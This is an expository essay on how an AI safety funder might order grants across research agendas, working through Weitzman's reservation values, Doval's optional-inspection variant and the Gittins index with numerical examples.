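# Dividing a limited budget among AI safety research agendas: index rules, heuristics and dependence between agendas

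## The funder's problem: agendas, costs and what each grant reveals

Deciding how to spend a research budget under uncertainty is a classic problem in statistics, economics and operations research. A funder has limited money and several lines of research to choose from, but cannot be sure what any of them will deliver. Often the only way to find out is to fund some of the work, so a grant pays for research and also provides information about where the next grant should go. Funders of AI safety, the research that aims to keep advanced AI systems reliable and under human control, face this problem because the field has many competing approaches and specialists disagree about which will matter.

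An agenda is a line of safety research that a funder can back on its own. One example is interpretability, in which researchers look inside a trained neural network and try to work out how it produces its outputs. Another is the science of evaluations, which the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes as the search for measurements of AI capabilities that are accurate and robust enough to base decisions on. The institute, a British government research body, also works on control, which studies whether an AI system could get round the restrictions and monitoring placed on it. A fourth agenda belongs to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. It is building "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor other AI systems and set guardrails for them, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and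 Germany*.

A project is one grant-sized piece of an agenda. A pilot is a cheap first piece of work that gives the funder some evidence about what the agenda is worth. For interpretability, a pilot might be a six-month attempt to find a behaviour deliberately planted in a small model. If the team fails, the funder has that evidence before paying for the same attempt on a large model.

The boundaries between agendas are partly a matter of choice. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a July 2026 dataset that traces the field back to 2005, sorts its history into 18 directions, some of which merged into the mainstream while others faded out. The theory takes the list of agendas as given, but a funder has to draw it up first, and a different list can lead to a different division of the budget.

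### Why the money is limited

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses, also forecasts about $350 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026.

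In the late 2010s, the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, argued that limited funding and too few researchers made trade-offs between kinds of safety research inevitable. Funding has since multiplied, but it is still scarce because each dollar has other uses. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports, so a weak safety grant competes with good grants in other causes as well as with better safety grants.

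Funders also cannot count on the new money arriving when they want it. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes the head of one philanthropic organisation, who says that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed safety funding would be if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspects that the field's established donors also hold much of their wealth in AI. A funder who takes this risk seriously has a reason to care about the order of grants as well as their total.

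### One split, or a sequence of grants

If the funder must divide the money once and can never revise the division, it estimates what each agenda will return for a given sum and picks the best split. This is a fixed plan, which names every grant in advance, so later research results cannot change it. An adaptive plan lets later grants depend on earlier results, and its best first grant may not be the one that looks best on its own.

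Research managers faced this problem long before anyone funded AI safety. The British statistician John Gittins wrote his 1968 thesis on the optimal allocation of resources in chemical research, and in 1971 he published a method for selecting projects in sequence. Mathematicians already knew a closely related problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Allied scientists had made little headway on it during the Second World War. In the 1970s Gittins found that the best policy has a simple form. The manager computes one number for each competing project and gives the resource to the project with the largest number (Glazebrook, Hodge and colleagues, 2014, *Stochastic scheduling*).

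The economist Martin Weitzman studied a related problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He asked how to search among options of unknown value when inspecting each one costs money and the searcher will keep only one. He also had job hunters and bargain hunters in mind, but his opening example is a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a product and has two candidate technologies, alpha and omega. Because both make the same product, the firm will use at most one.

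Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Future savings are discounted at 10 per cent per period. Developing alpha alone has an expected net present value of 55.5, and developing omega alone has one of 19.7. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer, and its expected saving is higher, so a department that may develop only one technology should choose alpha.

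Now suppose the department can try one technology, see the result, and then decide whether to try the other. If it starts with alpha and finds the saving of 100, it should stop, since trying omega as well would lower the expected value to 85.8. If it finds the saving of 55, trying omega is slightly better than stopping, with an expected value of 56 rather than 55. Starting with alpha and following this rule is worth 55.9. If the department starts with omega, it has a one in five chance of finding the 240 and not having to pay for alpha, and otherwise it tries alpha. This plan is worth 56.3, so it is better to start with omega, even though omega looked much worse than alpha.

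The gap between 55.9 and 56.3 is tiny, so the example doesn't show that order always matters a great deal. It does show that how much a project is worth and when to develop it are separate questions. Without alpha the department would lose almost 37 of its 56.3, and without omega it would lose less than 1, yet the better plan develops omega first. This depends on the department being free to respond to what it learns from omega. If it committed itself to developing both technologies, omega first, regardless of omega's results, the same arithmetic would give about 50.2, which is worse than developing alpha alone.

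### Three agendas and some terms

In a smaller example for safety research, a funder is considering three agendas, A, B and C. Each has a pilot that costs 1 and immediately reveals the agenda's value, in the same units as the cost. After funding as many pilots as it chooses, the funder uses the best agenda it has revealed and drops the others. It must pay for an agenda's pilot before it can use the agenda, so B has a cost even though its value is certain. If the funder pays for no pilots, it gets nothing.

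| Agenda | Cost of pilot | What the pilot may reveal | Expected value | Expected value less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 6 for certain | 6 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 40 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 4 | 3 |

The numbers are made up, and real ones would be much less certain. A might stand for a promising method that either works or doesn't, B for reliable work that is modestly useful, and C for a long shot.

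An agenda's state is everything the funder knows about it at a given moment. Before its pilot, A's state is an even chance of 10 or 0. Afterwards, it is either "worth 10" or "worth 0", so A has three possible states. B has two and C has three, which gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 situations the funder could face. A policy is a rule that specifies, for each situation, which pilot to run next or whether to stop.

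One can write down the best policy by hand for 18 situations, but ten agendas with three states each produce 59,049. Weitzman observed that one could in principle work through all the cases, starting with one unopened option and building up, but that the computation would be "of unwieldy proportions" unless there were very few options.

An index is therefore appealing, because the funder can compute it for each agenda from that agenda's state alone. An index policy funds the agenda with the highest index. If an eleventh agenda is added, the funder computes its index and doesn't have to recompute the other ten. An index is easy to invent, and the expected value minus cost in the table is one example. Gittins and Weitzman found indices that give the best possible policy, each for a particular class of problems.

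Outside those classes, funders use heuristics, which are simple allocation rules that have not been proven optimal for the problem at hand. The AI Security Institute says that in choosing research areas it considers how severe and widespread a harm could be, how much the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government-backed body is the right one to work on the solution. These criteria are sensible, but they don't determine which project to fund first or what result should make the institute stop. A rule that has been proven optimal also becomes a heuristic when someone applies it to a problem the proof doesn't cover, which happens easily in research funding.

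One such problem is the hard budget, a fixed sum that the funder cannot exceed and that has no value if left unspent. The example with A, B and C has no hard budget, so the funder may pay for all three pilots and keeps whatever it does not spend. Under a hard budget of 2, it could pay for only two pilots and would gain nothing by stopping after one. Many real programmes have a yearly allocation that lapses if unspent. Weitzman warned that his rule no longer settles the order when the searcher may open only some of the boxes, as under a hard budget.

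### How results add up

So far, the payoff has depended only on the best agenda. Other payoff rules are possible, and the choice of rule can matter more than any of the estimates.

The best-only rule suits agendas that do the same job. If two teams develop rival ways of detecting that a model is deceiving its users, and a developer will adopt only the better one, the second-best method adds nothing. The payoff is therefore the maximum of the revealed values. The funder also has less to track, because only the remaining pilots and the best value found so far matter.

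When two agendas address separate problems, the value of getting both is the sum of their individual values. For example, better defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks are useful whether or not anyone makes progress on AI-assisted fraud.

Other agendas are valuable only together. A developer who wants to rely on a monitor for its AI system also needs a trustworthy test of what could slip past that monitor, and the case for safety is incomplete without both. A simple model sets the payoff equal to the lowest of the agendas' values, so the payoff is zero if any one of them fails.

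Here is what the funder would have, before costs, after paying for all three pilots:

| What the pilots reveal | Only the best counts | Values add | All three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10, B 6, C 40 | 40 | 56 | 6 |
| A 10, B 6, C 0 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| A 0, B 6, C 40 | 40 | 46 | 0 |
| A 0, B 6, C 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With the same costs and probabilities, the funder should back all three agendas under one payoff rule and none under another. If values add, each agenda is worth more than it costs, so the funder should back all three, in any order, for an expected gain of 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. If all three are needed, the payoff is 6, and they succeed together only one time in twenty. Paying for every pilot then loses 2.7 on average. Trying C first and stopping at the first failure still loses 0.85 on average, so the right decision is to fund nothing.

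Safety researchers have often reasoned in roughly the best-only way. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that because nobody knows how future AI systems will work, different teams should start from different assumptions, which "makes it more likely that at least some of us will be right". On this view, it is acceptable for an agenda to fail if it covered a possibility that the others missed.

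Two agendas are independent if funding one neither changes nor reveals anything about the other, and their values do not interact. Otherwise they are dependent. Suppose two agendas both assume that future AI will resemble today's neural networks. One possibility raised in the Future of Life Institute interview is that researchers spend years making such networks safe and transparent, but advanced AI turns out to have an entirely different architecture. Both agendas would then fail, and early evidence of this from one should lower the funder's opinion of the other.

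A, B and C are independent except that the funder uses only the best of them. The pilot on A gives no information about C and does not change what C would deliver, but if C turns out to be worth 40, A's 10 is of no use. Weitzman's theory allows for this interaction and requires that the options be otherwise unrelated.

Agenda B has the highest expected value minus cost, at 5, followed by A at 4 and C at 3. A funder who could pay for only one pilot would choose B. This funder can see the result of one pilot before paying for the next, as Weitzman's research department could, and the department did best by starting with the technology that had the lower expected value.

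## Paying to find out which agenda is best: Weitzman's reservation value

In Weitzman's search problem, Pandora pays to open closed boxes one at a time and keeps only the largest reward she finds. She knows in advance the cost of opening each box and the probability of each possible reward inside. For a funder, each box is an agenda, opening it means paying for its pilot, and the reward is the agenda's value.

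His solution needs one number per agenda. Suppose the funder already has something worth s to fall back on, and only one agenda left to try. The pilot helps only if the agenda's value v turns out to be higher than s, in which case the funder gains v − s. It should therefore pay for the pilot if this gain, averaged over everything the pilot might reveal, is larger than the pilot's cost c. The reservation value is the s at which the two are equal:

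E[max(v − s, 0)] = c

Here E is the probability-weighted average. The funder should pay for the pilot if its fallback is worth less than s, and leave the agenda alone if the fallback is worth more.

For agenda A, which is worth 10 half the time and otherwise nothing, the equation is 0.5 × (10 − s) = 1, so s is 8. For B, which is certain to be worth 6, it is 6 − s = 1, so s is 5. For C, which has a one in ten chance of being worth 40, it is 0.1 × (40 − s) = 1, so s is 30. The order by s is C, A, B, the reverse of the order by expected value.

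Weitzman proved that it is optimal for the funder to pay next for the pilot of the untried agenda with the highest reservation value, and to stop once the best value it has found exceeds the reservation value of every untried agenda. The funder can set the order at the start because a pilot on one agenda reveals nothing about the others, so the results determine only when it stops.

### The rule applied to A, B and C

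The funder starts with C. One time in ten it finds 40, which is more than the 8 and 5 of the remaining agendas, so it stops with 40 − 1 = 39. Otherwise it has nothing and pays for A's pilot. If A is worth 10, that is more than B's 5, and the funder stops with 10 − 2 = 8. If A fails too, it pays for B and ends with 6 − 3 = 3. On average this gives

0.1 × 39 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3) = 8.85.

The other plans in this table either start with a different agenda and then continue as well as possible, or don't respond to results.

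| Plan | Average number of pilots | Average value of the agenda used | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with C (Weitzman's rule) | 2.35 | 11.2 | 8.85 |
| Start with A | 2.45 | 11.2 | 8.75 |
| Start with B | 2.9 | 11.2 | 8.3 |
| Pay for all three regardless | 3 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Take B alone | 1 | 6 | 5 |

For any given set of pilot results, the first four plans all end with the same agenda in use and differ only in how many pilots the funder pays for. C goes first because a success there makes the other two pilots unnecessary, even though C is the agenda the funder is least likely to end up using. Most of the improvement over taking B alone comes from being willing to try several agendas and keep the best. Choosing the right order adds at most 0.65.

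A funder who looks only one pilot ahead would start with B. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) give an example of the same mistake in which the searcher already holds 10 and can open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability one half, the second contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. If the searcher could open only one, the first would be better, with an average net gain of 1 rather than 0.6. When both are available, starting with the second is better, leaving the searcher with a net average of 11.4 rather than 11.3. Ranking the boxes by reservation value, 12 for the first and 13 for the second, gives the right order. The loss is small here, but Scully and Terenin point out that in other cases looking one step ahead can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

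### Why uncertainty raises the reservation value

The funder keeps a good result and drops a bad one, so it benefits when an agenda's possible values spread further apart while their average stays the same. The good results get better, and the funder can ignore the bad ones getting worse.

Consider an agenda that is worth R with probability p and nothing otherwise. If its pilot costs c, its reservation value is s = R − c/p. This equals (pR − c)/p, where pR is the agenda's expected value. Each agenda below has an expected value of 5 and a pilot that costs 1.

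| Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 40 |

Changing the value of a bad result does not change the reservation value, so long as the result stays below it. Suppose that A's failures were worth 7 instead of nothing. Its expected value would rise from 5 to 8.5, but its reservation value would still be 8. The funder could pay for A's pilot at any time, so the only reason to do it now, Weitzman argued, is the chance of a result good enough to end the search. A's failures still affect how much the whole plan is worth, since the funder may end up using one.

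This reasoning only covers results the funder is free to drop. If the pilot itself causes harm, for example because a technique it publishes also makes AI systems more dangerous, abandoning the agenda won't undo that harm, so the funder would have to add the expected harm to the pilot's cost.

A higher cost lowers the reservation value, most of all for long shots, because the funder has to pay for many failures per success. If every pilot cost 2 instead of 1, B's reservation value would fall from 5 to 4, A's from 8 to 6 and C's from 30 to 20. C would still go first, and the funder could be quite wrong about C without changing the order. If the other two pilots still cost 1, C's pilot would have to cost more than 3.2 before A overtook it. At the original costs, C's chance of success would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

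Delay also affects reservation values. In Weitzman's research department, omega takes twice as long to develop as alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) leaves out discounting and gives reservation values of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. With Weitzman's discounting, they drop to about 56 and 58. Omega's value drops so far because a slow project delays both its own result and the use of whatever the department already has. Omega is worth trying after alpha only if alpha saves 55 rather than 100, because omega's reservation value of 58 lies between the two.

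### Why no other plan does better

Weitzman's proof works by induction on the number of closed boxes. He supposed that the best plan starts with a box other than the one with the highest reservation value, and showed that a plan starting with the highest one would be worth more. This takes a lot of algebra. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016) gave a much shorter argument, using an idea from finance, in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, a paper about auctions.

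Suppose an outside backer pays for all the funder's pilots. In return, whenever the funder uses an agenda, the backer takes any value above that agenda's reservation value. Each pilot costs the backer 1. The backer has an even chance of collecting 10 − 8 = 2 from A, a one in ten chance of collecting 10 from C, and a certainty of collecting 1 from B. By the equation for s, the backer breaks even on average if the funder always uses an agenda that turns out to be worth more than its reservation value.

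Under this arrangement the funder pays for no pilots, but what it can get from an agenda is capped at s. It receives whichever is smaller, v or s. For A this capped value is 8 or 0, for B it is 5, and for C it is 30 or 0. Since the pilots are now free, the funder can't do better than to get the highest capped value every time. The average of that is

E[max over agendas of min(v, s)] = 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5) = 8.85,

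the same figure as before.

The real problem has no backer, so the funder pays for the pilots itself and keeps any value above the cap, s. If a pilot reveals a value above s and the funder then uses a different agenda, it has paid for the chance of getting that excess but doesn't collect it. Any plan is therefore worth the average capped value of the agenda the funder ends up using, minus the average amount above s that it finds but leaves unused. No plan can be worth more than 8.85.

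Weitzman's rule reaches that limit for two reasons. First, if a pilot reveals a value above the agenda's reservation value s, the funder always uses that agenda. The remaining reservation values are no higher than s, so the funder has no reason to keep searching. Second, the rule always selects the agenda with the highest capped value. An untried agenda's capped value is at most its reservation value, and the funder stopped because it had already found something better than that.

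The same accounting gives the expected loss from a worse order. A funder who starts with B always finds 6, which is 1 above B's reservation value, and then uses another agenda 55 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.55, the difference between 8.85 and 8.3. A funder who starts with A wastes 2 whenever A and C both succeed, which happens 5 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.1.

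### What the rule assumes

The backer breaks even only if the funder's decision to run a pilot is unrelated to what the pilot will find. The proof uses independence here. If A's success made C more likely to succeed, C's reservation value would change after A's pilot, and that pilot would be worth something for what it reveals about C. Weitzman thought that an agenda whose results reveal a lot about others should probably come earlier, but he saw no simple rule for how much earlier. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) proves that, in a version of the problem where the goal is to minimize total cost, recalculating the reservation values after opening each box keeps the cost within about 4.4 times that of the best plan with a fixed order.

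The rule also assumes that the funder uses only one agenda, and only after the search is finished. Weitzman warned that if projects can yield benefits while the search continues, it might be best to start with a cheap, safe one whose benefits are modest. B looks like such an agenda. If its reliable methods could protect AI systems during the years when researchers are still testing C, that would be a good reason to fund B first, but the reservation values don't account for it.

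Weitzman's rule assumes that a pilot reveals an agenda's full value, which real pilots rarely do. If a team finds a behaviour that was planted in a small model, the funder learns something about interpretability but not whether the method works on a large model. Weitzman also left out research that a funder pays for in instalments and can abandon if early results are bad, although he suspected that a similar rule would still work in that case.

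Weitzman's rule also requires that the options the funder has already examined remain available. A research team kept waiting may have moved on to other work by the time the funder comes back. Beyhaghi and Cai report that if the searcher must take each option when it appears or lose it for good, a simple threshold rule still secures at least half of the best achievable gain.

Finally, the rule subtracts costs from values, so the funder must be able to say how much safety a dollar should buy, and a dollar saved must be worth a dollar to it. The second condition roughly holds for a funder that can move unspent money to other causes, but it fails under a hard budget. The rule also maximises the average gain, so a funder who would accept a lower average for a smaller chance of ending up with nothing has a reason to move B forward.

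### Adopting an agenda without a pilot

A developer can adopt a safety method that nobody has tested on its systems, and a funder can back an agenda at full scale without a pilot. But in Weitzman's problem, the searcher must open a box before taking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied what happens if the searcher may take one box unopened, saving the cost of opening it but accepting whatever is inside.

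The change is harmless with A, B and C. B's pilot reveals nothing, so the funder can skip it and treat B as a sure 6. C and A both have reservation values above 6, so the funder still tries C and then A, and uses B if both fail. The average gain rises from 8.85 to 9.3 because the funder no longer pays for B's pilot in the 45 per cent of cases where it uses B.

The problem is harder when the agenda that the funder might adopt untested is itself uncertain. Doval gives each option a backup value as well as a reservation value. The backup value is the fallback b at which the searcher is indifferent between paying to inspect the option and taking it blind, and it solves E[max(b − v, 0)] = c. For agenda A, 0.5 × b = 1, so b is 2. If A were the only agenda left, the funder would adopt it untested with a fallback below 2, pay for the pilot with a fallback between 2 and 8, and take the fallback if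 it were above 8.

The two numbers are enough to decide what to do when one option is left, but not when there are more. In Doval's example, a student can visit schools before choosing one, at a cost of 0.25 per visit. School X is worth 1, 2 or 5 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and school Y is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Their reservation values are 4 and 2.5. If the student had to visit a school before choosing it, they would visit X first.

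If visits are optional, the student should visit Y first. If Y turns out to be worth nothing, the student takes X without a visit, since even X's worst result is better than nothing. If Y is worth 3, a visit to X is worthwhile. This plan gives an average of 2.625, while visiting X first gives 2.5625 and taking X without any visits gives 2.5. X is the better school both to visit and to take without a visit. Visiting X gives up the chance to save the cost of that visit, so no single number can rank X correctly for both purposes.

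Doval then adds a school Z, with a reservation value of 5, which is worth 10 with probability 0.05, 1.5 with probability 17/60, and otherwise nothing. The student should visit Z first. If Z is worth nothing, Y comes next, as before. If Z is worth 1.5, Weitzman's order of X before Y is optimal again, but only tied with the reverse order. If Z's middle value were 1.8, visiting X next would be strictly better, at about 2.66 against 2.63. So the order of X and Y can depend on what the student learns about Z, even though Z's value is independent of theirs. An index that the student computes for each school separately can't produce this, and Doval proves that no index rule is optimal in general.

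Weitzman's order is still optimal in some cases, for example when all inspections cost the same and the options differ only in how far their values spread around a common average. The only change is that the searcher may take the last option unopened. The order still works because the options most worth inspecting, those with the widest spread, are also the worst ones to take unopened.

For the general case, Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, showed that some optimal plan always has a fairly simple form. The searcher puts options in a fixed order and sets a threshold for each except the last. The searcher inspects them in that order until a result reaches its threshold, then switches to Weitzman's rule for everything that remains. If no result reaches its threshold, the searcher takes the last option unopened. The student's plan for X and Y has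 this form, with Y first and X last. Finding the right list is computationally hard in general, but a funder can do reasonably well without it. Fu and colleagues note that at least one of two simpler rules, Weitzman's rule or taking the option with the highest expected value unopened, always secures at least half of the best achievable gain. For A, B and C, Weitzman's rule alone secures 8.85 of the possible 9.3.

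## Funding research in stages: the Gittins index

Weitzman's rule covers agendas whose value a single pilot reveals in full. Research usually proceeds in stages, and Gittins solved a problem of this kind. For example, a funder pays for a year of interpretability work, gets some results and some evidence about the agenda's value, and then decides whether to pay for another year or move the money elsewhere. The funder may return to interpretability later.

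In the standard version, time passes in rounds, and the funder backs exactly one agenda per round. That agenda produces a reward, which may be zero, and moves to a new state. The chance of each new state depends only on the agenda's current state. The other agendas produce nothing and stay exactly as they were, so the funder can resume any of them where it left off. A reward that arrives one round later is worth g times as much, where the discount factor g lies between 0 and 1. The funder wants the highest possible average of

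r₀ + g r₁ + g² r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward in the first round, r₁ the reward in the second, and so on. Rewards from different agendas add up here, whereas in Weitzman's problem only the best agenda counted.

### Reward per unit of discounted time

Take one agenda on its own, and suppose the funder will back it for at least one round and then stop according to some rule, such as "stop after two failures in a row". The rule may use only what the funder has seen so far. For each rule one can work out the expected discounted reward before stopping, and also the expected discounted time, in which the first round counts as 1, the second as g and the third as g². The Gittins index is the highest ratio that any stopping rule achieves:

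G = max over stopping rules of E[discounted reward before stopping] / E[discounted time before stopping]

Suppose a long shot succeeds with probability 0.2. If it succeeds, it yields 1 in every round, starting with the first. If it fails, it never yields anything, and the funder knows this after one round. With g = 0.9, a reward of 1 per round forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Stopping rule | Discounted reward | Discounted time | Ratio |
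|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after one round | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Stop on failure, otherwise after 3 rounds | 0.54 | 1.34 | 0.404 |
| Stop on failure, otherwise after 10 rounds | 1.30 | 2.10 | 0.619 |
| Stop on failure, otherwise never | 2 | 2.8 | 0.714 |
| Never stop | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

The best rule is to drop the agenda if it fails and keep it for ever if it succeeds, so the index is 0.714. For any chance of success p and discount factor g, the same calculation gives

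G = p / (1 − (1 − p)g).

The index is also the sure reward per round that would make the funder indifferent between the long shot and a reliable agenda. If the reliable agenda yields λ every round, backing it for ever is worth 10λ. Trying the long shot first has a 0.2 chance of success, which is worth 10. If it fails, the funder has lost one round and moves to the reliable agenda, so the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10λ = 2 + 7.2λ. The two options are equal when λ is 0.714. Wang (2023), in *The Gittins Index Is Optimal for Dynamic Allocation with Conditionally Independent Filtrations*, notes that the ratio was Gittins's original definition, and proves again that the two definitions agree.

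If the reliable agenda yields 0.5 per round, the funder should therefore start with the long shot. Doing so is worth 5.6 in total, compared with 5 for funding only the reliable agenda and 5.54 for funding the reliable agenda for one round before trying the long shot.

### How much of the index comes from learning

The long shot's expected reward in the first round is 0.2, but its index is 0.714. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call this difference the learning component. It reflects how uncertain the funder is about the agenda and how much of that uncertainty funding it would resolve. The reliable agenda has no learning component, so its index equals its expected reward of 0.5.

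Evidence usually builds up more slowly than in this example. Suppose an agenda consists of many similar projects, each of which yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the funder doesn't know the success rate. Scully and Terenin describe such an agenda's state by two counts, a for successes and b for failures. A funder with no evidence who considers every success rate equally likely starts with a = b = 1. The next project's expected chance of success is a/(a + b). Weber's lecture slides, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, tabulate the indices for g = 0.9. The agendas below all have an even chance of success on the next project.

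| Successes and failures counted | Index | Learning component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.703 | 0.203 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.635 | 0.135 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.581 | 0.081 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.545 | 0.045 |

A funder should therefore prefer the agenda with the shorter record when two agendas look equally good, and sometimes even when that agenda looks worse. In one of Weber's clinical trial comparisons, a drug with counts of 2 successes and 3 failures has a slightly higher index than one with 6 successes and 7 failures, even though its success rate is 40 per cent rather than 46 per cent.

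### The theorem and Weber's proof

The main result is that if the agendas are independent and don't change while unfunded, it is optimal to fund the agenda with the highest Gittins index in every round. Gittins and his colleague D. M. Jones presented this result at a conference in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974, and Gittins returned to it in a 1979 paper. Few people had expected so simple an answer. Weber repeats a story from the mathematician Peter Whittle about a well-known researcher who, when another asked what he would say if someone had solved the multi-armed bandit problem, replied that it "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

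Weber lists more than twenty later papers that proved the theorem again or recast it, including his own *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (1992). That paper avoids the usual interchange argument, which compares plans by swapping the order of their steps. The slides explain the proof with a gambler who has to pay to play, and the same explanation works for a funder.

Suppose each agenda has an owner who charges the funder a fee for every round. The fair fee is the highest one at which the funder would still back the agenda for at least one more round, with the option to stop after any round. This fee equals the Gittins index, which is 0.714 for the long shot.

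If the long shot fails, the funder would stop paying 0.714, so the owner cuts the fee to the agenda's new index, 0. If it succeeds, the agenda's index rises to 1, but the owner leaves the fee at 0.714. The fee therefore never goes up, and always equals the lowest index the agenda has had so far. Weber calls this fee the prevailing charge. The proof then has three steps.

1. No plan makes a profit on average. The owners have set the fees so that the funder can at best break even on each agenda, and switching between agendas that at best break even can't produce a profit. For every plan, then, the expected discounted rewards are no larger than the expected discounted fees.

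2. The index policy pays the highest fees. An agenda's fees depend only on its own progress, so the funder can change when it pays them but not what they are. Since fees never rise, always backing the agenda with the highest current fee puts all of them in descending order, and discounting makes large early payments count most. In Weber's example one sequence of fees is 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and the other is 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. The best merged order begins 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7. With g = 0.9 these six payments are worth 58.9. Paying the same six by alternating between the agendas, starting with the 10, gives 57.1.

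3. The index policy breaks even. A plan falls short of breaking even when it abandons an agenda whose index is above its fee. A funder that walked away from the long shot after a success would give up the profit that was meant to cover the failures. The index policy doesn't do this, because it stays with an agenda until the fee drops.

The index policy's rewards therefore equal its fees. Any other plan's rewards are at most its own fees, which are at most the index policy's fees. With the long shot and the reliable agenda that pays 0.5, the index policy's fees have an average discounted total of 5.6, so no plan can be worth more than that. In the short proof of Weitzman's rule, the backer who takes everything above a cap serves the same purpose as these fees.

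Weber's 1992 paper also proves that the value of the best plan is a submodular function of the set of available agendas, which means that adding an agenda to a list is worth no more than adding it to only part of that list. For example, the long shot is worth 2 on its own, but adding it to the reliable agenda raises the total only from 5 to 5.6. A funder that already has many good independent agendas therefore has less to gain from finding another.

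### Short timelines as a discount

A funder of safety research has reason to discount later results, even if it only cares whether they arrive in time. Suppose that each year there is a constant chance h of an event that makes any later research too late, such as companies deploying the systems it was meant to make safe. A result that arrives t years from now is in time with probability (1 − h)^t, so the funder should multiply its ordinary discount factor by 1 − h. If it would otherwise use 0.95 and h is 10 per cent, the combined factor is 0.855. Scully and Terenin use the same equivalence in the other direction, replacing a discount factor with a constant chance that the whole process ends.

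The table below gives the index of an agenda that yields 1 per year if it succeeds, for a funder that discounts only for the risk of being too late.

| Yearly chance h of being too late | Average number of useful years | Index if p = 0.5 | Index if p = 0.2 | Index if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
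| 20% | 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The reliable agenda's index stays at 0.5 whatever h is. The agenda with a one in five chance should come before it if h is below 25 per cent and after it if h is higher. As h rises, the index falls most for the agendas least likely to succeed, because each success takes many failed rounds and short timelines leave few rounds. Two funders who agree completely about what an agenda might achieve can still rank it differently because they disagree about timelines.

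Delay also lowers an agenda's index, even when success is certain. If an agenda takes t rounds and then delivers a single reward r, its index in Weber's slides is r gᵗ(1 − g)/(1 − gᵗ). Suppose one agenda delivers 30 after five rounds and another delivers 4 after one round. At g = 0.9 their indices are 4.3 and 3.6, so the slower agenda is funded first. At g = 0.7 they are 1.8 and 2.8, and the order reverses.

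This treatment of timelines works only if h is the same for all agendas and the funder's choices do not affect it. An agenda that might delay dangerous systems, or otherwise give researchers more time, would change the discount factor for all the others, and its index would omit that benefit.

### Deadlines and changing risks

The theorem also requires h to stay constant. Suppose the funder knows that exactly two rounds remain. Agenda X delivers 10 after two rounds of funding, while agenda Y delivers 6 after one round and nothing after that. Within the time available, the best reward per round is 5 for X and 6 for Y. A funder that ranks them by this ratio backs Y first, has no time to finish X, and ends up with 6. Backing X in both rounds would have delivered 10.

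Without the deadline, Y should go first. At g = 0.9, Y followed by X is worth 14.1, and the other order is worth 13.9. The deadline changes the answer because the round spent on Y uses up time that X needed. The third step of the proof then fails, because the funder pays fees of 6 for Y and 5 for X but collects only 6.

Scully and Terenin illustrate the difficulty with a queue in which a job incurs a penalty once it has waited too long. The job's state would have to include its waiting time, which grows while the server works on other jobs, but the theorem requires that a job's state change only while it is being served. Similarly, a deadline gets closer for every agenda, including the ones the funder isn't backing. A constant discount factor avoids the problem because it shrinks all future rewards in the same proportion, so two agendas compare the same way next year as they do today. The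 Whittle index extends Gittins's idea to agendas that change while unfunded, but usually without a guarantee of optimality.

Uncertainty about h is also enough to break the condition. Suppose the funder thinks h is equally likely to be 5 or 30 per cent. The average risk in the first year is 17.5 per cent. If five years pass and it is still not too late, that is evidence for the lower figure, and the average risk falls to about 9.5 per cent.

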